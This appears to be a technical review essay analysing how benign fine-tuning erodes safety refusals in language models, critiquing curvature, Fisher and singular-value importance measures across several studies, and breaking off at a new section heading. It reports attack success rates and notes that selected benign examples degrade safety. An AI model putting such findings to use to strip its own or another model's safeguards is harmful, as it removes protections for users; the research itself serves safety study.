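Inside the sensitive subspace, initial orthogonality makes the term in t negligible. The t² term remains, so the weighted drift is at least about ½γt². The safety loss is roughly half the square of that drift, or γ²t⁴/8. The corollary in the main text has an extra factor of λ, but γ already includes the curvature, and the appendix proof ends with γ²t⁴.

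A model with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, makes the mechanism concrete. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x + cxy and the safety loss ½λy². Only y matters for safety, and the first gradient is (−1, 0), which has no y component. Training therefore starts by raising x. Once x has reached t, however, the fine-tuning loss slopes along y with gradient ct, so training also pushes y down, to about −½ct². The safety loss is then

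½λ(½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, doubling the training time from t = 1 to t = 2 increases the safety loss sixteenfold, from 0.125 to 2.

Springer and colleagues offer this law to explain why safety seems to fail suddenly. It fits a model that holds steady for a while and then deteriorates quickly, but it is a less natural explanation for refusals that drop within five steps, because t⁴ is very small at the start. A slight initial overlap would do more damage early on. If the first gradient in the example were (−1, 0.05), the overlap would move y by 0.05t and the curvature would move it by 0.05t². The overlap would cause most of the drift until t = 1, although it is only 5% of the gradient.

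### Drift into sharp directions, and flat directions that sharpen

Suppose a developer removes the y component of every update in the two-weight example. Then y never moves, x grows as before, and the safety loss stays at zero however long training lasts. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss still pushes toward y, but removing the y component cancels that push at each step. The t⁴ argument doesn't apply here because it requires the weights to follow the full gradient.

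Springer and colleagues nevertheless describe projection as a "snapshot solution" that fails unless it is continually updated to follow the sensitive subspace. In the example, a fixed projection works perfectly if it applies throughout training, as in the CurvDelta method of Xiao and colleagues. Such a projection can fail only if the safety loss has a different shape, one in which the sensitive directions change.

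A small modification is enough. Let the safety loss be

½ · 100 (y + 0.1x²)²

At the origin, the curvature is 100 along y and zero along x, exactly as before. A developer who measured it there would again hold y fixed and let x move freely. With y fixed at zero, the safety loss is 0.5x⁴, and both the curvature and the sharpest direction change as x grows:

| x | Safety loss | Curvature along x | Tilt of the sharpest direction toward x |
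|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.06 | 1° |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 12° |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 23° |

The original score was correct and would still have passed a test with small perturbations, but it describes only one point. At x = 2, the quadratic estimate from the origin still predicts no loss.

This model also has a completely safe path, the curve y = −0.1x². Someone who recomputed the flat direction after each small step would follow it, lowering y by 0.4 by the time x reached 2. A fixed projection blocks the movement in y needed to stay on the curve. So the case for updating a projection during training depends on how fast the sharp directions turn, which the coupling strength γ doesn't measure.

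Drift and turning can even cancel each other. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x + 0.1xy and the safety loss is ½ · 100 (y + 0.05x²)². All three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition hold at the origin, with γ = 1, so the law predicts a safety loss of 0.125 at t = 1. But training lowers y by about 0.05t² while it raises x to about t, so the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel, and the actual safety loss at t = 1 is less than one millionth. If a developer uses projection to hold y at zero and protect safety, the safety loss rises to 0.125, and the projection causes nearly all of it.

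This example exposes a gap in the proof. The error in the quadratic formula for the safety loss can grow as the cube of the distance moved. Since that distance is proportional to t, the error can be of order t³, which is larger than the predicted t⁴ loss when t is small. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the law over any range of t, because the error may exceed the predicted loss early in training, and the expansion of the path becomes inaccurate later.

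In an appendix, Springer and colleagues let F vary along the path and also require γ to exceed a constant that reflects how fast the sensitive subspace rotates. The canceling example doesn't meet this requirement. The rotation contributes a term in t², the same order as the drift, though they present it as a minor correction. Damage of order t⁴ can happen when the Alignment Instability Condition holds, but they overstate the case by calling it "structurally inevitable."

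### Measuring the overlap with sharp directions

Springer and colleagues tested parts of this theory experimentally. To find the sensitive subspace, they took 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and computed the gradient of each answer's probability with respect to each weight matrix. They compressed every gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection and estimated F from the compressed gradients. For every type of weight matrix, a few eigenvalues of this estimate were much larger than the others.

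That result is consistent with low-rank sensitivity, but at least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues would be zero for any model, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The steep decline among the first 100 is more informative, although gradients on similar refusals may share a large common component, which would be enough to produce one dominant eigenvalue.

They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights into the sharp directions. For a change ΔW to a weight matrix, with R as the random projection, they define

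Overlap Score = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW))

where vec(ΔW) is the change written out as one long list. Apart from the missing factor of ½ and the compression, this is the quadratic estimate of the damage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, gave each resulting model 520 harmful requests, and had another language model grade the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). These are the average grades:

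| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca instructions, 100 at random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Math problems, 100 at random | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca instructions, 100 selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
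| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was high for the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful one, and much lower for the three benign datasets. This is evidence that the sharp directions at the start of training are related to the damage at the end.

However, the Overlap Score did not clearly separate the most interesting dataset, the selected Alpaca examples, from the benign ones. These examples are ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Training on them raised Llama's grade to 3.70, about the same as training on the bad advice did. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain the score. The bad-advice datasets are easier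 to detect without the score, since anyone who reads them can see what is wrong.

Under LoRA, the Overlap Score did not clearly track harm, even though LoRA produced some of the worst results in the table. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds intruder dimensions (new leading directions that the original F doesn't cover), or that its updates are more strongly coupled to safety through curvature. They tested neither explanation. They also state that not all fine-tuning increases harmfulness. Llama's grade was 1.11 before LoRA training on summaries or math and 1.10 after.

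The Overlap Score also depends on the size of the update. Doubling an update quadruples its score, so a dataset could score high because it moved the weights far rather than because it moved them in sensitive directions. Dividing the score by the squared size of the update would distinguish these cases.

The Overlap Score also requires a finished update, so developers can use it to decide whether to release a model, but not to anticipate problems before training. Because F comes from the starting weights, the score's success would be evidence that the update drifted into directions that were already sharp, or overlapped with them from the first step, but not that flat directions had sharpened.

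Springer and colleagues did not measure the t⁴ law. That would take a series of checkpoints from one training run and a measure of safety loss that, unlike a five-point grade, doesn't hit a ceiling. They did not measure γ either, calling the necessary second-order analysis "computationally prohibitive". But the acceleration ∇g g takes fairly little compute, since standard software can multiply a Hessian by a vector using a few times the compute of a gradient. The difficult part is finding the sensitive subspace of a full-size model accurately enough to project onto it.

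### Sharpening in the last layers

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the curvature before and after training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. This cut its attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 6.2% to zero. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, which took only 25 updates at their settings. The attack success rate rose to 59.6%, and for Qwen2.5-7B it rose from zero to 67.5%.

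At each stage, they estimated the Fisher matrix for every weight matrix from 100 harmful prompts and the refusals to them, and recorded its largest eigenvalue, a measure of curvature. Safety training lowered this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Benign fine-tuning then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones. It rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's down-projection. This matrix writes the result of the layer's main computation back into the model's running state. For comparison, they trained a separate model on science questions and measured the curvature for answering them. After the same benign fine-tuning, that curvature rose by a factor of only 1.2 in the same matrix.

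Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on routing in the model's last layers. In their account, earlier layers represent whether a request is harmful, and the last layers direct that representation toward a refusal or an answer. Benign fine-tuning leaves the representation alone but makes the routing sharp, so that further small updates easily disrupt it. If they are right, they have measured a change in sensitivity during training.

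They also tested whether fine-tuning must initially conflict with safety to damage it. Using one published method, they ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, and trained on the 100 that matched least. The attack success rate still reached 53 to 55%, depending on the amount of earlier safety training, compared with 63 to 83% for random examples. With a second ranking method, it reached 62 to 71%. This fits the claim that fine-tuning can damage safety even when its gradients don't initially point toward damage. But a poor match with harmful examples doesn't prove that a gradient avoids refusal's sharp directions, and as the two-weight example showed, even a small overlap with those directions can matter early on.

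The contrast with general ability is weaker than the two curvature figures suggest. The Llama model's accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, the safety-trained Llama fell from 63.1% to 47.2%. Refusals clearly suffered more, but the 25 updates also lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points, so they changed a good deal besides the routing of refusals.

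### Cause or symptom

The sharpening could be a result of the lost refusals, because Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, with fixed refusals as the labels, instead of the true Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, showed why this matters. For a model with outputs f(xₙ) and a squared-error loss, the two matrices are

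true Fisher = Σ ∇f(xₙ) ∇f(xₙ)ᵀ

empirical Fisher = Σ rₙ² ∇f(xₙ) ∇f(xₙ)ᵀ

where rₙ is the model's error on example n. The empirical version shrinks to zero as the model learns to reproduce its targets, even if its outputs remain just as sensitive to the weights. If the model starts to get the targets wrong again, the empirical version grows.

For a model that chooses between refusing and answering, let a single weight w be the log-odds of refusing, and let p be the resulting probability of a refusal. The true Fisher information for w is p(1 − p), while the empirical version with refusal as the target is (1 − p)²:

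| Probability of refusing | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, before safety training | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 99%, after safety training | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 96.7%, after benign fine-tuning | 0.0011 | 0.032 |

Here safety training reduces the empirical Fisher by a factor of one hundred, and benign fine-tuning then increases it by a factor of eleven. These changes are about the size of those Guo and colleagues found. The true Fisher changes by a factor of nine during safety training and three during fine-tuning. Throughout, a unit change in w shifts the log-odds of refusing by exactly one.

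Their choice of prompts makes the problem worse. They took the 100 harmful prompts from their safety-training data, so the model had already been trained on these refusals for five epochs. Before that training, it would often have refused in different words, which the empirical Fisher counts as an error. The hundredfold flattening may largely reflect how well the model had learned GPT-4o's wording.

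However, a change in the size of the errors can't easily explain why the curvature rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones. If every error grew by the same factor, the gradients would grow by that factor in every layer. The pattern suggests that fine-tuning also changed how errors affect different parts of the network, but it doesn't prove this. An error in a language model is a list with one number for every possible next word. Fine-tuning can change which words the model wrongly favors, and gradients from different errors may reach different depths. Sampling the answers from the model would give the true Fisher and remove much of the doubt, and Kunstner and colleagues point out that this takes no more compute than using fixed answers.

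If sharpening causes the collapse, it should also appear before refusals start to fail. Guo and colleagues report the curvature only before and after the 25 updates, so their results don't show which came first. Training methods that limited the sharpening also reduced the early damage to refusals, but these methods restrict the updates in other ways that might explain the reduction.

Even a real increase in the largest eigenvalue would not show that a flat direction had become sharp, because the direction that was already sharpest might have become sharper. The original ranking of directions would then remain a good guide. One could check this by taking the sharpest direction after fine-tuning and computing its curvature under the earlier Fisher matrix.

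### What activation patching adds

Guo and colleagues looked for causal evidence by moving activations between the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned copy. They gave both models the same harmful prompt, then replaced one model's layer output with the other's at the position where the answer begins. They measured the refusal margin, the gap between the scores of the leading refusal word and the leading compliance word. The effect grew with layer depth. Putting the safety-trained model's last-layer output into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original margin, and the reverse replacement turned the safety-trained model's margin negative.

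The 96.9% figure is weak evidence about which layers contain the important changes. After the last layer, a language model only rescales that layer's output and converts it into word scores. Replacing the output therefore replaces almost the entire computation of the first word, and the result would be close to 100% even if all the important changes had occurred in the first layer.

The weaker effect of replacing earlier layers is more informative in principle, because if activations from the middle of the safety-trained model still lead to compliance, something later must have overridden them. But Guo and colleagues replaced the activations only at the position where the answer begins. Later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations at every word of the prompt, which would limit the effect of an early replacement regardless of which layers caused the compliance. Swapping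 the weights of the last down-projection between the two models would directly test the matrix that sharpened, much like the layer swaps in *Correctness vs Efficiency*.

The word scores read out at each layer support their account better. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. Also, after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had lost all information about which requests are harmful.

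Starting every answer with "I'm sorry" also reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. This is weaker evidence because a refusal is the most natural continuation whether or not the model identifies the request as harmful. In a model whose earlier safety training used only 256 examples, the rate was still 34.9% with the same opening.

### How sharp is aligned safety?

The two teams disagree about how sharp the curvature is at the start. In Springer and colleagues' theory, refusal in an aligned model depends on a few sharply curved directions, and this sharpness makes refusal fragile. Guo and colleagues find that extra safety training greatly lowers the curvature, and that the sharpness returns only after that training.

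The two papers agree on the shape of the spectrum, but that shape can stay the same even if every eigenvalue falls a hundredfold. On average, Guo and colleagues' largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety, compared with 27% for science questions. Springer and colleagues never compared a model before and after alignment, so "sharp" in their results can only mean sharper than other directions in the same model.

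The absolute level of curvature still matters for the theory. If safety training had reduced the curvature a hundredfold, the weights could move ten times as far for the same safety loss. Yet the Llama model with this training ended at an attack success rate of 59.6%, not much better than the 75.4% of the model without it. The model with 256 safety examples did worse than either, at 85.7%. Either the curvature rose again within 25 updates, as Guo and colleagues argue, or the empirical Fisher greatly understated the aligned model's curvature. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given where their prompts came from.

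Springer and colleagues found that Overlap Scores were generally higher in the query and key matrices, which control what each word attends to, while Guo and colleagues emphasize the down-projections of the last layers. These results are compatible, because the first describes where updates meet existing curvature and the second describes where curvature grows, but they would lead developers to protect different weights.

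### Evidence without the Fisher matrix

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning makes safety more sensitive to weight changes comes from *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which doesn't rely on curvature estimates. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues moved each model's weights in 100 random directions and measured how its attack success rate changed with distance. They summarized the results with a score called VISAGE, which is the average of 100% minus the attack success rate over a fixed range of distances, so a higher score means that safety withstands larger random changes.

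They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a benign instruction dataset, choosing the examples by the size of their gradients:

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
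| Large gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Part of the fall in VISAGE comes from each model's higher attack success rate before its weights are perturbed, but that can't explain all of it. After training on examples with moderate gradients, Qwen's attack success rate rose by 3.7 points, while its VISAGE score fell by 13. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests, but smaller random changes to its weights were enough to break those refusals. An ordinary safety test, which leaves the weights unchanged, would have missed most of this deterioration.

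Small random perturbations measure the average curvature over all directions, as in Springer and colleagues' formula. Most of those directions start out flat, so Bach and colleagues' results fit the idea that flat directions become more sensitive during training.

They also fit a simpler explanation, in which the same directions matter as before but fine-tuning has moved the model closer to the point where it becomes unsafe. Suppose a model remains safe as long as its weights stay within a distance of 1 from their starting point, counting only movement in the sensitive subspace. At first it can move by 1 in any direction in that subspace. After fine-tuning has moved it by 0.8 in one direction, it can move only 0.6 at right angles to that before it becomes unsafe, so random changes break its safety sooner.

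To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to track the same directions through training. They could select directions that are flat for refusals at the start, fine-tune the model, and then measure the true Fisher curvature along them again. If the curvature has risen, the original scores are out of date. If it is still low but moving the weights a realistic distance along these directions changes refusals, the original scores may have been incomplete from the start.

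## The case that low-scoring directions were never inert

A direction's score can rise sharply while every weight stays where it is, because the score depends on the inputs as well as on the weights. The Fisher matrix is an average over examples. If a share p of the data is of kind B and the rest is of kind A, then

F = (1 − p)F_A + pF_B

Suppose a direction has a curvature of 50 on B and zero on A. If B makes up a thousandth of the data, the average curvature is 0.05 and the direction looks flat. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on B alone, the curvature is already 50 before the first training step.

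In the previous section's two-weight example, x was flat at the start, and training made it sharp. Under the third view, the direction instead had a role from the start, but few inputs in the data depended on it or the measure couldn't detect it. Later training only exposes that role. This view is easier to test than the second, since the effect should already appear in the original model given the right inputs or a better measure.

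### Small singular values that training produced

This criticism applies most strongly to singular values because computing them requires no data. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, treated small singular values as noise and proposed an algorithm to remove them. Their later work on language models gives reasons to keep them.

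To decide which singular values contain learned information, Staats and colleagues needed to know what a matrix with no information looks like. Random matrix theory supplies this baseline. Take a large m-by-n matrix, with m no larger than n, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation s. Nearly all its singular values will lie between

s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n (1 + √(m/n))

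and follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. A network's weights start out random, so departures from the law are signs that training has reshaped the matrix.

BERT's up-projection expands 768 numbers to 3,072, so m/n is 1/4 and the singular values of a random matrix of that shape lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times s√n. A trained value of 0.2 on that scale is below the lower limit, so training has shrunk it, just as it has enlarged a value of 2. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, and no singular value can fall below it, so shrinkage can't be detected this way.

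Staats and colleagues found departures from the random baseline at both ends of the spectrum in BERT's up-projection, in the up- and down-projections of Pythia (a language model with public checkpoints from throughout training), and in several matrices of Llama-8B. The attention-output matrices, which combine the results of the attention step, mostly stayed close to the baseline.

They then compared each matrix's input singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the input covariance. For each singular vector, they recorded the cosine of the angle between it and the closest eigenvector. In the BERT matrix, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for the vectors with the largest and smallest singular values, whereas the best match for a random vector in 768 dimensions would be a little over 0.1. In Pythia, the vectors with the largest singular values began to align with the data within the first 1,000 updates,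 but those with the smallest did so only late in pretraining.

A match with the lowest-variance eigenvector counts as much toward the overlap as a match with the highest, so the overlap doesn't measure how much the inputs vary along the matching eigenvector. It shows that the matrix's weak directions are related to the data, but not that they affect the output.

Staats and colleagues removed singular values from Pythia a tenth at a time, from all matrices of one type, and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every matrix type. But in the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing tenths from the middle. The model had not been fine-tuned, so these components already mattered when pretraining ended. This is fairly direct evidence for the third view, although the experiment tested removing components,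 not making small changes to them.

### Random-looking weights can also matter

Agreement with the random baseline doesn't prove that a direction is irrelevant. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues compare small image classifiers trained in two ways. One was trained normally and reached 53% accuracy. The other reached 44% and was trained in the lazy regime, where rescaling the output lets the network learn while its weights stay close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values from three layers hardly affected the first network but clearly hurt the second.

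Staats and colleagues also froze the first two layers of another network at their random starting values and trained the rest, and the network reached 46% accuracy. The frozen layers contained no learned information, but when singular values amounting to 80% of the total in those two layers were removed, the network fell to random guessing. A fully trained network given the same treatment dropped only from 53.5% to 50%. The later layers had learned to use the particular random mixture that the frozen layers produced, so they depended on its details.

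The Marchenko–Pastur law can help identify components that training has visibly changed, but components that still look random may also be necessary. A pruning method that deletes every random-looking component therefore risks removing some that the model needs.

### The BERT experiment before and after fine-tuning

The fine-tuning result that Staats and colleagues emphasize most, mentioned earlier, is that removing the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values hurts accuracy only when done after fine-tuning. They tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and removing the values before fine-tuning had no effect larger than the variation between five random seeds. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the work, they report that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning.

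They conclude that small singular values matter mainly after a model has been fine-tuned. Under this interpretation, the experiment supports the second view, because fine-tuning gives the weak components a role they lacked before.

But fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing components only if they are removed beforehand. That repair can be extensive, as it was for Hsu and colleagues' truncated BERT model. So the BoolQ result could have occurred even if the smallest components were equally important before and after fine-tuning.

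It would help to measure the damage to pretrained BERT right after the removal, before any repair, and to measure BoolQ accuracy after fine-tuning, removal and a second round of fine-tuning. The Pythia results suggest that the first measurement would show some damage, at least in the projection matrices. The smallest tenth may also not contain the same directions before and after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can change the order of the singular values.

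*Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, an individual's project on the smaller model DistilBERT, found that the smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning and became less important with longer training. This is thin evidence against the idea that fine-tuning keeps storing more of the new skill in them.

Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning an aligned model may erase its alignment. None of their experiments involved safety training, so this is a guess based on results from a reading-comprehension task.

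### Uses too rare to raise the average

Curvature is a more defensible measure than singular values because it accounts for both the data and the rest of the network. But averaging can hide directions where the loss curves sharply only for single memorized passages. Merullo and colleagues describe the individual contributions as largely canceling, but contributions to the Fisher matrix are never negative, so averaging can only dilute them, and many diluted contributions can still add up.

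Their edit to the language model OLMo-2 7B works as follows. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and computed the K-FAC matrices A and G for the weight matrices in its feedforward layers, sampling the outputs from the model so as to get the true Fisher. With the eigenvectors of A and G as the columns of U_A and U_G, they rewrote each weight matrix as

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

Each entry Cᵢⱼ is the amount of the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ that W contains. They kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total, set every other entry of C to zero, and converted the result back into a weight matrix. They did this to two matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

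Before any editing, activations at layer 22 along the flattest half of the input directions were 23.1% stronger on memorized text than on ordinary text. Along the sharpest tenth, they were 26% stronger on ordinary text. These differences are moderate, so ordinary text also activates the flat directions, though less strongly.

The edit had very uneven effects on the model's abilities. All figures are percentages:

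| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotes exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
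| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

The damage could be narrow. On one word problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, then answered 220 instead of 260. Rare facts suffered more than common ones. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities barely changed. This fits the averaging account, because common facts contribute more to the average. Some reasoning also suffered, with scores falling from 70.8% to 62.4% on a test of following directions and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects.

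General damage to the model is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, even though small errors can ruin recitation. The memorized passages require 48 correct tokens in a row, so a model that gets each one right 93% of the time would complete only about 3% of them. Merullo and colleagues compared their K-FAC edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to delete. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more (from 19.0 to 23.6, compared with 22.8 for K-FAC), yet the model could still recite 60% of the quotes and solve 61% of the word problems.

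Each removed direction was flat, but together they held up to 40% of the curvature in the edited matrices. The rule for choosing them also ignored the size of Cᵢⱼ. By LeCun, Denker and Solla's saliency formula, removing a large amount of a flat direction can raise the loss substantially even on average text. The rise in perplexity is a sign that this happened. Part of the lost ability may therefore come from large changes along many directions, whose effect the quadratic formula would have predicted correctly, rather than from hidden sharpness on rare examples. Merullo and colleagues rely mainly on earlier studies for the sharpness of single examples, and describe the flat directions as only potentially sharp for a few examples.

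The consequences are less certain for further training than for pruning. A method that trains in directions that are flat on general text might overwrite facts and arithmetic, but adding a small update is different from deleting existing content. Xiao and colleagues' models, which trained in directions that were flat on a preservation set of web text, kept more factual knowledge than full fine-tuning did. Merullo and colleagues did no training after their edit, but they expect that further training would tend to bring back memorized text. That would mean the model also stored the text outside the removed directions.

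### Directions that matter only for unfamiliar inputs

Some directions seem to have no use on familiar data, not even a rare one. In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) looked for such directions in a network with one hidden layer and 4,810 weights, trained on small images of handwritten digits. The network was small enough for them to examine every direction.

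They computed the training Jacobian, a matrix J that describes how the final weights depend on the starting weights. If someone shifts the starting weights by a small δ and repeats the training exactly, the final weights shift by about Jδ. Training amplifies shifts along directions where J has a singular value above one and shrinks them where the value is below one. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent with tiny steps multiplies a shift along a direction of curvature h by e^(−ht) after time t. If the curvature is zero, the factor is exactly one, so the shift doesn't change.

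About 3,000 of the 4,810 singular values were extremely close to one, and the matching directions, which Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk, were nearly the same before and after training. About 500 directions had values above one, and about 750 had values clearly below one. Along a typical bulk direction, the prediction held for shifts from 0.001 to 1,000.

They then changed the trained network's weights by one unit along each direction and measured the effect on its predictions. On test images of digits, changes along the bulk had almost no effect. On images of random noise, those changes had about as much effect as changes along other directions, and on digits with inverted colors they were no longer much weaker.

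For example, if a corner pixel is zero in every training image, the weights that multiply it can't affect the output. They therefore get no gradient and keep their random starting values. Inverting the colors sets the pixel to its maximum value, and all those random weights then affect the output.

The inputs largely determine which directions are idle. In an untrained network, Belrose and Scherlis found about 600 directions with almost no influence on predictions for digits, but only about 65 for random noise. The idle directions for digits overlapped strongly with the bulk. Networks trained from different random starts had similar bulks, as did a network trained with shuffled labels, but a network trained on noise had almost no bulk. This suggests that fine-tuning on a new task with the same kind of inputs would leave mostly the same directions idle, while fine-tuning on a new kind of input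 would make some of them affect predictions.

Belrose and Scherlis also tried training only in the bulk. The network learned almost nothing until they allowed it about 4,000 directions, many of which lay outside the bulk proper. Training in everything except the bulk worked about as well as ordinary training. Low Hessian curvature is a weaker condition than belonging to the bulk, and training can succeed outside the sharpest Hessian directions. The failure of bulk-only training is expected, because a direction that can't change the outputs on digits can't reduce the errors on digits. This is also a difficulty for the first view, because the safer a direction is for a given set of inputs, the less a model can learn in it about those inputs. Directions with no effect on the old inputs are therefore useful only when the new task brings new inputs.

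The experiment did not include fine-tuning, since each network trained on only one dataset. Belrose and Scherlis repeated part of it on a network with 61,706 weights and again found most singular values close to one. But computing the singular values alone took hundreds of processor-days, and they could not obtain the directions in time to test their effects. It is unknown whether large language models also have a bulk of singular values close to one.

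### Shortcuts in the tail of an update

Low-scoring components of a fine-tuning update can also affect behavior. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update ΔW, applied singular value decomposition to it, kept only the components with the largest singular values, and added the result back to the original weights.

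Sun and Troitskii were looking for shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. In the MNLI dataset, for example, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is often true when the two share many words. A model that relies on shared words does worse on pairs where the pattern fails. Sun and Troitskii measured the difference in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that don't.

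They tested three models of up to 7 billion parameters. Keeping 5% to 20% of the singular values reduced the accuracy gap by 42 to 68% on CivilComments, where comments that mention certain social groups are more often labeled toxic, and by 23 to 45% on three other datasets. The abstract gives the largest reduction as fivefold, but 68% is about threefold. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points in every case. Keeping the smallest singular values, or a random selection, gave a worse trade-off.

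Judged by overall accuracy, the usual measure of success, 80 to 95% of the update's components looked dispensable, but removing them changed which examples the model got wrong. This finding concerns the update, not the original weights. A weak direction of ΔW may be a strong direction of the original matrix, so the finding doesn't show that the model's own low-scoring directions had hidden roles.

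The tail contains most of the update's components and much of its strength, since about three quarters of the components were needed to reach 90% of the squared singular values. Removing so much also moves the model back toward its original, less biased state, and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement comes from this. Shrinking the whole update by a constant factor would have been a useful comparison. Their method runs without group labels, but choosing the best number of components from the measured gap requires them.

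Removing the smallest components doesn't always remove a shortcut. In one test, Sun and Troitskii put a marker in front of every negative film review in the training data, so the model could rely on the marker and ignore the review. In the smallest model, keeping only a fifth of the components reduced the gap caused by the marker by only 24%. The gap nearly disappeared when 5% were kept, but by then the model had almost returned to its original state. They suggest that fine-tuning puts whatever is most widely useful in the largest components, which here was the shortcut. They didn't train the truncated models further, so it isn't known whether a removed shortcut would return.

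### Does the fault lie with the score?

A defender of importance scores can reply that a score is only meant to hold for the data used to compute it, so curvature measured on digits need not predict behavior on random noise. The definition of inertness at the start of this report specifies a behavior and a set of inputs, and by that definition the bulk directions in Belrose and Scherlis's network are inert on digits. The first and third views can therefore both be right about the same direction.

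The reply is sound for Fisher curvature and input variance, but not for singular values, which are computed from the weights alone and so have no stated range of validity. The Pythia experiments are direct evidence against singular values. Merullo and colleagues' results are an intermediate case. Their text came from the same training mixture as the memorized passages, so the wrong kind of input doesn't explain the problem. The average curvature was accurate, but someone who cares about arithmetic needs the curvature on arithmetic, which is easy to compute if they think of arithmetic beforehand.

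Small datasets can also miss rare behaviors entirely. If a behavior comes up in one of every 1,000 passages, a random sample the size of Xiao and colleagues' preservation set has a 77% chance of containing no example of it. A large enough sample would include examples, but the other passages would still dilute their effect on the score, so a rare behavior that matters needs to be scored separately.

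Fine-tuning makes the reply less reassuring, because its purpose is often to expose the model to data unlike what it has seen. It also makes the third view testable, because one can score the same directions on both the old data and the fine-tuning data before training begins. If a direction is flat on the old data but sharp on the fine-tuning data, it already had a role on the fine-tuning data before training. None of these four studies made this comparison on a model about to be trained further.

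Keeping the update small is the only general protection for inputs that nobody has thought of. The length of the change in a layer's output, ΔWx, is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the length of x. In a language model, many layers receive inputs that a normalization step has scaled to a fixed length, about 64 for a width of 4,096, and then adjusted by a learned rescaling. If the rescaling leaves the length unchanged, an update whose largest singular value is 0.01 can shift such a layer's output by at most 0.64, whatever the prompt. This limit applies to each layer separately, and later layers can still amplify the shift.

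## Whether low-rank fine-tuning amplifies weak directions

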